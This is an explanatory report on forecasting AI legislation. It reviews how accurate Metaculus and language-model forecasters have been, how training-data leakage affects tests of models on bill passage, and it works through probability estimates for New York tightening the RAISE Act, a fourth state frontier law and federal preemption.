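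The study was partly a reply to critics who had called the site's AI forecasts "near chance", citing a score of 0.237. Metaculus answered that this figure came from a small subset of the questions, and argued that 0.207 is a respectable score on hard questions. If an event's true probability is between about 30% and 70%, even a perfect forecaster will average worse than 0.207 on it, because the expected score, *p*(1 − *p*), is above 0.207.

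To estimate the role of luck, Metaculus assumed that the Community Prediction gave the true probability for each of the 64 questions and simulated the outcomes many times. Nearly a quarter of the simulations scored worse than the actual 0.207. The result is therefore consistent with a well-calibrated crowd, one whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, but as Metaculus acknowledged, it doesn't prove that the crowd was well calibrated.

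The reply rebuts the charge of "near chance" but doesn't compare the community's score with the base rate. If 30% of the questions came out "yes", a forecaster who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.21, about the same as the community. The simulation also treated the 64 questions as independent, but one surprise in AI progress can settle several at once, so the true margin of error is wider.

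Metaculus scores may also overstate how well crowds forecast bills, because Metaculus averages a forecast's score over the whole life of a question. If a crowd says 50% on the first day of a three-day question and 95% on the other two, the 95% forecast counts twice as much. If a governor promised to sign a bill but took weeks to do so, the crowd's easy forecasts during those weeks would raise its average score.

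Forecasts did better on the questions that asked for a number or date, scoring 0.096 against 0.172 for a forecaster who treated every value in the range as equally likely. This score, the continuous ranked probability score, is the average Brier score over every possible cut-off in the range. It would suit questions such as "When will a tenth state enact a frontier law?" better than a single yes-or-no deadline.

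It is unclear how far these results apply to AI law, because the questions covered computing hardware, company funding and research topics as well as legislation and export bans, and Metaculus gave no separate score for laws.

### Language models as general forecasters

Language models can answer thousands of forecasting questions for little money, which could solve the problem of small samples. The best controlled test with a separate score for politics is Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), which tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions about events between July and December 2024.

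A model trained after the events could have read about the outcomes, so Lu chose models whose training data ended by July 1, 2024, before the events took place. Each model received up to 30 short news summaries per question. For 334 questions, she collected the news afterwards and excluded articles published after a cut-off date. For the other 130, she collected it on the day each question opened, which ruled out later articles. The models did about equally well on both sets, which suggests that little information about the outcomes leaked into the news collected afterwards.

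Each model answered every question five times, and Lu scored the median.

| Model | All questions | Politics and governance |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.120 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.128 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.169 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.274 | 0.296 |

OpenAI's o3 scored best of the twelve models. Its score was better than the 0.149 that an earlier study found for the human crowd, but the two are only roughly comparable because the questions were different. Expert forecasters whom Metaculus paid to answer 198 of the questions did significantly better than any model.

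The wording of the request had a large effect on scores. Some researchers had suggested that asking models to write fiction draws out more of their knowledge, so Lu also asked each model for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss an event that has already happened. With this prompt, o3's score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, a larger difference than the gap between o3 and GPT-4o.

The encouraging politics score may not carry over to forecasts of AI law, because the category included questions such as when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate and whether their approval ratings would pass a threshold. A model can use polls and schedules to answer those, but a governor's private negotiations over a bill do not appear in the news until someone leaks them. The average question also closed 38 days after the forecast, whereas a legislator or company planning for a frontier law needs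 an answer a year or more ahead.

Live tests avoid leakage because nobody knows the answers when the models reply. A team of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best automated forecasters in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and the lead was statistically significant in three of them. By May 2026 the professionals were still ahead of every individual system, but ordinary users had lost most of their advantage over the systems, and one system had finished 33rd among 1,130 entrants in a public tournament.

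ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, had a similar ranking in October 2025, with scores of 0.081 for the top human forecasters and 0.101 for the best model. A straight-line projection from that date had models matching the top forecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, so a model could match the top forecasters overall and still be poor at predicting which bills a governor will sign.

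### Language models on the passage of AI bills

Only one test comes close to the subject of frontier laws. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict which AI bills become law. It used 99 already decided bills from the paper's dataset of 1,260 AI policies, of which 38 had been adopted and 61 had failed.

The prompt contained a summary of the bill and its provisions, a request for the probability that the bill would pass, and a historical hint that only 14 of the 558 AI bills in Congress since 2015 (2.5%) had become law. In some runs it also listed up to eight earlier events connected with the bill. In the most elaborate version, eight copies of a model played different roles, exchanged views for three rounds, and passed the result to a final model.

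The score was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of adopted bills and the share of failed bills that the method predicted correctly. Random guessing scores about 0.50.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model with the bill's summary and the 2.5% hint | 0.80 |
| Simple rule: is it a US federal bill or not? | 0.86 |
| Model with earlier events added | 0.89 |
| Eight-role simulation | 0.96 |

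The simple rule beat the model that was given the bill's text. The rule works because Congress enacts so few bills, while other governments in the sample adopted most of theirs. In the earlier statistical models, too, a bill's place in the legislature helped predictions more than its subject did.

Adding earlier events raised the score above the rule's, but 64% of the bills had no recorded events, so the gain came entirely from about 36 bills. Many of the events came from expert analyses published after the bill's date. An analyst who knows that a bill passed will tend to pick out the events that led to its passage, and a model can use that selection as a clue to the outcome.

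The 0.96 is even less trustworthy. In the simulation, 64% of the bills came before the models finished training, so the models may have remembered the outcomes. Le and colleagues tried to hide the answers by deleting phrases such as "vetoed" and "signed into law" from the summaries, but that doesn't remove what a model learned in training. When they asked several models directly about events after the models' official training dates, some knew the answers.

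Other results in the same paper also suggest that memory is a likelier explanation than the simulation for the near-perfect score on passage. When the task was to predict whether a policy would help or hurt each affected group, splitting the work among separate role-playing copies lowered the score by 0.07 to 0.12, and letting them talk for many rounds brought no consistent gain. It would be odd if the method failed at that task and worked almost perfectly on passage.

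Even a true balanced accuracy of 0.89 would be less useful for forecasting AI bills, because 38% of the bills in the test had passed, compared with 2.5% of the 558 AI bills in Congress. A method that correctly classified 89% of the bills that passed and 89% of those that failed would identify 12 of the 14 AI bills that became law, but it would also wrongly predict that about 60 of the 544 failed bills would pass. Only about one in six of the bills it expected to pass would have done so. Balanced accuracy also ignores how confident each forecast was, so it can't show whether bills given a 70% chance of passing do so about 70% of the time.

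Each new model is more likely to have read about the outcomes it is asked to forecast. The models that Lu tested could not have read about the SB 1047 veto, the moratorium vote or the signing of the RAISE Act. A model trained in 2026 has almost certainly read about all three, so asking it to predict them would test its recall. Any news search it ran would also return some of the same facts. For such models, the bills that legislators file in the 2027 sessions are the first fair test, provided that someone records the forecasts, the wording of the questions and the date before the votes.

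## Combining the evidence: three worked forecasts

The forecasts below address the three questions that matter most to companies and legislators: whether New York will tighten the RAISE Act, whether a fourth state will enact a frontier AI safety law, and whether Congress will displace the state laws. All three have a deadline of December 31, 2027, so the 2027 legislative sessions will test them. They illustrate a method, and several of the numbers are judgments. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

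### Why start from an outside rate

An outside rate is a base rate that a forecaster looks up before considering the details of the case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated its value with a textbook project that his team expected to finish in about two years but that took eight. After they made that estimate, a colleague recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had needed at least seven years.

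Better evidence comes from the forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained group. Forecasters who compared a case with similar past cases, one of several techniques taught, tended to be more accurate, though they may have been better forecasters anyway.

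Skeptics object that a one-off political fight has no similar past cases. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, a forum post, expresses doubt that the skill of the best forecasters carries over to the AI questions that matter most for decisions. It also quotes two old forecasts of when AI would match general human ability. One started from a historical rate, based on the years without success since the field's founding conference in 1956, and gave a median date of 2072. The other reasoned from growth in computing power and gave 2034. Progress since then has made the 2034 forecast look much better.

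Newsom's usual veto rate was a bad guide to SB 1047, but Hochul's was a better guide to the RAISE Act than the market price. Every political fight is unique in some way, so the objection that a bill is too unusual for base rates is useful only when someone can name the unusual feature and estimate how much it changes the odds. Adjustment factors are a way to include that estimate in the forecast.

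### Which outside rate?

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn asked how likely a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis was to live to sixty-one. Fifty-year-olds, Englishmen and people with tuberculosis have different survival rates, and the man belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group's rate to use the reference-class problem.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects all the main views of probability that give guidance about what to believe. Many philosophers had thought it was fatal only to the view that a probability is a frequency. But someone who treats probability as a degree of belief must still decide which past cases should shape that belief. Hájek wrote that theories that avoid the problem do so by giving no such guidance.

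Hájek's solution was to treat every probability as conditional. A bill has one probability of passing given that it is a New York bill and another given that it is a frontier AI bill, and neither is the single correct one. He conceded that this leaves open which probability to act on.

In practice, a forecaster can average the rates from several reasonable classes, which limits the damage from any one bad choice. Small classes need a further correction that pulls their rates toward a broader one:

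adjusted rate = (*k* + *w* × *m*) / (*n* + *w*)

Here *k* is the number of successes in the small class, *n* is its size and *m* is the broader rate. The weight *w* is the number of imaginary cases the forecaster adds at the broader rate. For example, 3 of 16 frontier bills (19%) became law in 2025 and 2026, compared with about 12% of AI bills in general. With a weight of 10, the adjusted rate is (3 + 10 × 0.12) / (16 + 10), or 16%. With 1,600 bills instead of 16, the correction would almost disappear. The weight of 10 is a judgment, because one small class contains too little information to determine it.

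### Adjusting with odds

Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a 20% chance is 0.20 / 0.80, or odds of 0.25. To take account of new evidence, a forecaster multiplies the odds by a factor:

factor = probability of seeing the evidence if the answer will be yes / probability of seeing it if the answer will be no

If the evidence is twice as likely in the "yes" case as in the "no" case, odds of 0.25 become 0.50. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, here 0.50 / 1.50, or 33%.

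Multiplying factors is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Governor Hochul's remarks about AI "kill switches" followed the Hugging Face intrusion, so giving each its own factor would partly count the same evidence twice. The New York forecast below therefore uses one factor for both.

### Will New York tighten the RAISE Act?

The answer is yes if, by the deadline, New York has enacted a statute that does at least one of the following to developers of frontier models:

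- requires someone independent to examine their safety practices
- lets an official or a court stop or limit the training or release of a model

New regulations don't count. If the governor signs a bill on condition that legislators change it, the question resolves based on the agreed changes. This avoids the dispute traders faced over the original RAISE Act.

The RAISE Act 2.0 would qualify on both grounds. Its other provisions would not be enough on their own, including the risk assessments every 90 days and the fines of up to $1 million a day that BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* describes. The criteria omit the bill's number, S10731, because that bill will lapse at the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year term ends. A question that named it would then resolve "no" even if legislators passed an identical text in 2027.

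| Reference class | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| New York proposals in one year | 714 laws and 16,078 bills in 2025: 4.4%, or 8.9% if every proposal had a copy in the other chamber | about 7% |
| Frontier bills in all states | 3 of 16, pulled toward 12% | 16% |
| States tightening a young consumer privacy law | 5 cases in 31 state-years | 16% |

The privacy figure uses the 18 states that followed California by 2025. Five of them substantially tightened their laws, after a combined 11 years. In Francis's account, the other 13 had gone a combined 20 years without doing so. That account does not cover every amendment, so the true rate is probably higher.

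The average of the three rates is 13%, which gives starting odds of 0.13 / 0.87, or 0.15. Three factors then apply:

- The legislature's record: ×2. Both chambers approved a ban on unsafe releases in June 2025, and the Senate sponsor of that bill also leads the new one.
- The governor's response to the July intrusion: ×2.5. Besides her remarks in September, Hochul signed a law on children's use of chatbots in October and launched an AI research center with $55 million behind it, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The factor assumes that she would act this way in 75% of cases where a stricter frontier law follows and in 30% of cases where none does.
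- Company opposition: ×0.6. Legislators dropped audits and release bans from earlier New York and California texts. The factor would be lower still if Illinois had not enacted audits with OpenAI's support.

The result is 0.15 × 2 × 2.5 × 0.6 = 0.45, or 0.45 / 1.45 = 31%.

This forecast is most sensitive to the factor for the governor's behavior. Hochul was campaigning when she made her remarks, and she has previously refused to defend a state law after federal policy changed. The forecast falls to 15% if her behavior is no evidence (a factor of 1) and rises to 42% if the factor is 4.

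Her next budget could change the figure much more. New York governors can put policy measures into the annual budget, as Hochul did in 2025 with a law on AI companions, and these measures don't have to pass as separate bills. Suppose she would propose an audit rule in her budget in 40% of the cases where a stricter law follows and in 2% of the cases where none does. A proposal would then replace the factor of 2.5 with 20, and the forecast would rise to 78%.

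### Will a fourth state enact a frontier law?

The answer is yes if, by the deadline, a state other than California, New York and Illinois has enacted a law requiring developers of models above a stated computing threshold to publish a safety framework or a summary of one. The duties can take effect after the deadline. Connecticut's whistleblower rule does not qualify.

The yearly adoption rate gives a direct estimate. If each of *n* states has a chance *r* of adopting in a year, the chance that at least one does is:

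1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

With the 3.1% rate so far and the 47 remaining states, the result is 1 − 0.969^47, or about 77%.

Three adoptions are too few to establish the rate that precisely, so averaging over several plausible rates is better. A rate of 1% gives a 38% chance of at least one adoption, 3% gives 76%, and 6% gives 95%. The average is 69%, lower than 77% because the chance can't exceed 100%, so a high rate adds less than a low rate takes away. Averaging also allows for states reacting to the same news, which can make a whole year good or bad for such bills.

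Party control hardly changes the estimate. States under full Democratic control have adopted frontier laws at a rate of 10.3% a year. Thirteen of them still had none during the 2026 sessions, so the chance that at least one adopts in a year is 1 − 0.897^13, or 76%. If the November elections raised the number of such states to 16, the chance would be 83%.

Two other reference classes give slightly lower answers. For two of three earlier types of law (breach, consumer privacy and biometric), a fourth state had acted by the end of the year after the third. Adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure makes that 3 in 5, or 60%. The second class is the nine states besides California and New York that considered frontier bills, one of which has enacted a full law. If nine more states consider such bills in 2027 with the same chance each, the chance that at least one enacts a full law is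 1 − (8/9)^9, or 65%.

The average of 69%, 60% and 65% is 65%, or odds of 1.86. The adjustments are:

- The July intrusion: ×2. Most legislatures have not met in regular session since it happened, and it could have an effect like ChoicePoint's on the breach laws.
- OpenAI's campaign for matching state laws: ×1.5. It weakens the usual opposition to a plain copy.
- White House pressure: ×0.8. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted their frontier bill after the White House intervened. Missouri's AI liability bill met resistance because the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband money. Republican-led states are probably more exposed to this pressure, and none of them has adopted a frontier law anyway, so the factor is close to 1.
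- Weak incentive to copy: ×0.8. The outside rates partly reflect this already, since New York and Illinois had the same reason not to act.

The factors multiply to 1.92, and 1.86 × 1.92 = 3.57, which is a probability of 78%.

The yearly rate is the most important assumption. Applying the same factors to a rate of 1% alone would give 54%, while a rate of 6% would give 97%. The 2027 sessions will be the best evidence about that rate.

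### Will Congress displace the state laws?

The answer is yes if a federal law enacted by the deadline expressly bars states from enforcing the framework, incident-reporting or audit duties in at least one of the three state laws, even if the bar takes effect later. Executive orders, court rulings and conditions on federal money don't count, and neither does a decision by Illinois to accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own.

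Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* has similar criteria, but forecasters could easily miss that it resolves "no" if California repeals or materially alters SB 53 before federal preemption takes effect. A major California amendment in 2027 could therefore lead to a "no" even if Congress later overrode all three laws.

The criteria do not require new federal safety duties, because Congress can override state rules without replacing them. LawAI cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which overrode state laws on airline "rates, routes, or services" while reducing federal regulation.

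| Reference class | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technology subjects that states regulated first | 6 overrides in 122 subject-years | 4.9% |
| The newer subjects only, since 2000 | 1 in 88 subject-years, pulled toward 4.9% with a weight of 40 | 2.3% |
| Serious attempts since 2022 to override state privacy or AI laws | 0 of 5, plus one imaginary success and one failure | 14.3% |

The five attempts are the privacy bills of 2022 and 2024, the AI moratorium and the defense bill of 2025, and the FRONTIER Act, which had not passed by early December 2026. The deadline is almost 13 months away, but the extra month makes little difference to a yearly rate. The average is 7.2%, or odds of 0.078.

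The current proposals resemble past overrides, which supports a higher number. The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress rarely displaces state law without a federal replacement and that major preemption laws have usually had support from both parties. These laws tend to pass when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule, and before state regulation is deeply entrenched. The FRONTIER Act fits this description well, which justifies a factor of 3.

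The 99 to 1 vote against the 2025 moratorium should not lower the forecast much. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a clear rejection but sees lasting pressure to centralize authority over AI. A bill that imposes federal duties is also a different proposal from the one senators removed.

Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 justifies a factor of 0.5. Democratic leaders can block a federal ceiling on state laws, and Trahan, a lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has moved toward letting stronger state laws stand. The approaching start dates of the New York and Illinois laws justify a factor of 1.5 because they put pressure on Congress to act, as the start date of California's law did before the federal spam law of 2003.

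The result is 0.078 × 3 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.175, or 15%.

Here the choice of reference class matters most. A forecaster applying the same factors would get 5% starting from the newer subjects alone and 27% starting from the five recent attempts. The lower estimate assumes that AI will follow the pattern of spyware and data breaches, on which Congress never overrode the states. The higher one assumes that repeated attempts by party leaders make AI a different case.

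### Comparison with market prices

Several prediction markets have covered federal preemption, with different rules and deadlines. Their prices are easier to compare when converted into yearly chances. If a market's price implies probability *P* with *m* months left, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(12/*m*), assuming the chance stays constant over time.

| Manifold question | Date of price | Price | Months left | Implied yearly chance |
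|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any federal law preempting state AI regulation by January 3, 2027 | November 2025 | 38% | about 14 | 34% |
| Same | March 2026 | 24% | about 10 | 28% |
| Moratorium on nearly all state AI regulation before 2030 | December 2025 | 34% | about 49 | 10% |
| Federal law preempting SB 53 by November 2028 | April 2026 | 50% | about 31 | 24% |

The worked forecast of 15% is toward the low end of this range, partly because Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* counted laws that only penalize states for regulating AI and laws that preempt only some kinds of AI regulation. The 38% also dates from the weeks when House leaders were trying to add preemption to the defense bill. Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* required a much broader ban but allowed other routes, including a court ruling.

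The SB 53 market's 50% price provides almost no evidence, although the market looks like the best match. It had one trader and 50 mana of trading, so 50% may just be the opening price. All of these prices also predate the July intrusion and the November elections.

The chance of a federal safety law provides a different check on the displacement forecast. Democratic leaders are unlikely to accept preemption without federal duties, so displacement in 2027 should not be much more likely than Congress passing a safety statute. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 35% chance that the federal government would require safety checks on AI models before January 20, 2029, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). That is about 12% a year, and it includes regulations and executive orders. A 15% forecast for displacement therefore makes sense only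 if federal legislation has become much more likely since then.

A later forecast gives some support for that. In July 2026, 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance of either happening that year at 21%. With less than half the year left, that implies a higher yearly chance than the August 2025 price, though an executive order is much easier to produce than a statute. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* stood at 32% in March 2026, but some bans on exporting AI software would also count, so it is weak evidence about safety law.

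### Scoring the forecasts

Anyone can score the three forecasts in January 2028. If New York does not tighten its law, a fourth state acts and Congress does not, the Brier scores will be 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, an average of about 0.06. That average would reflect a lot of luck, because the expected average is 0.17 even if the probabilities of 31%, 78% and 15% are exactly right. If New York did tighten its law and the other results were the same, the average would be 0.18.
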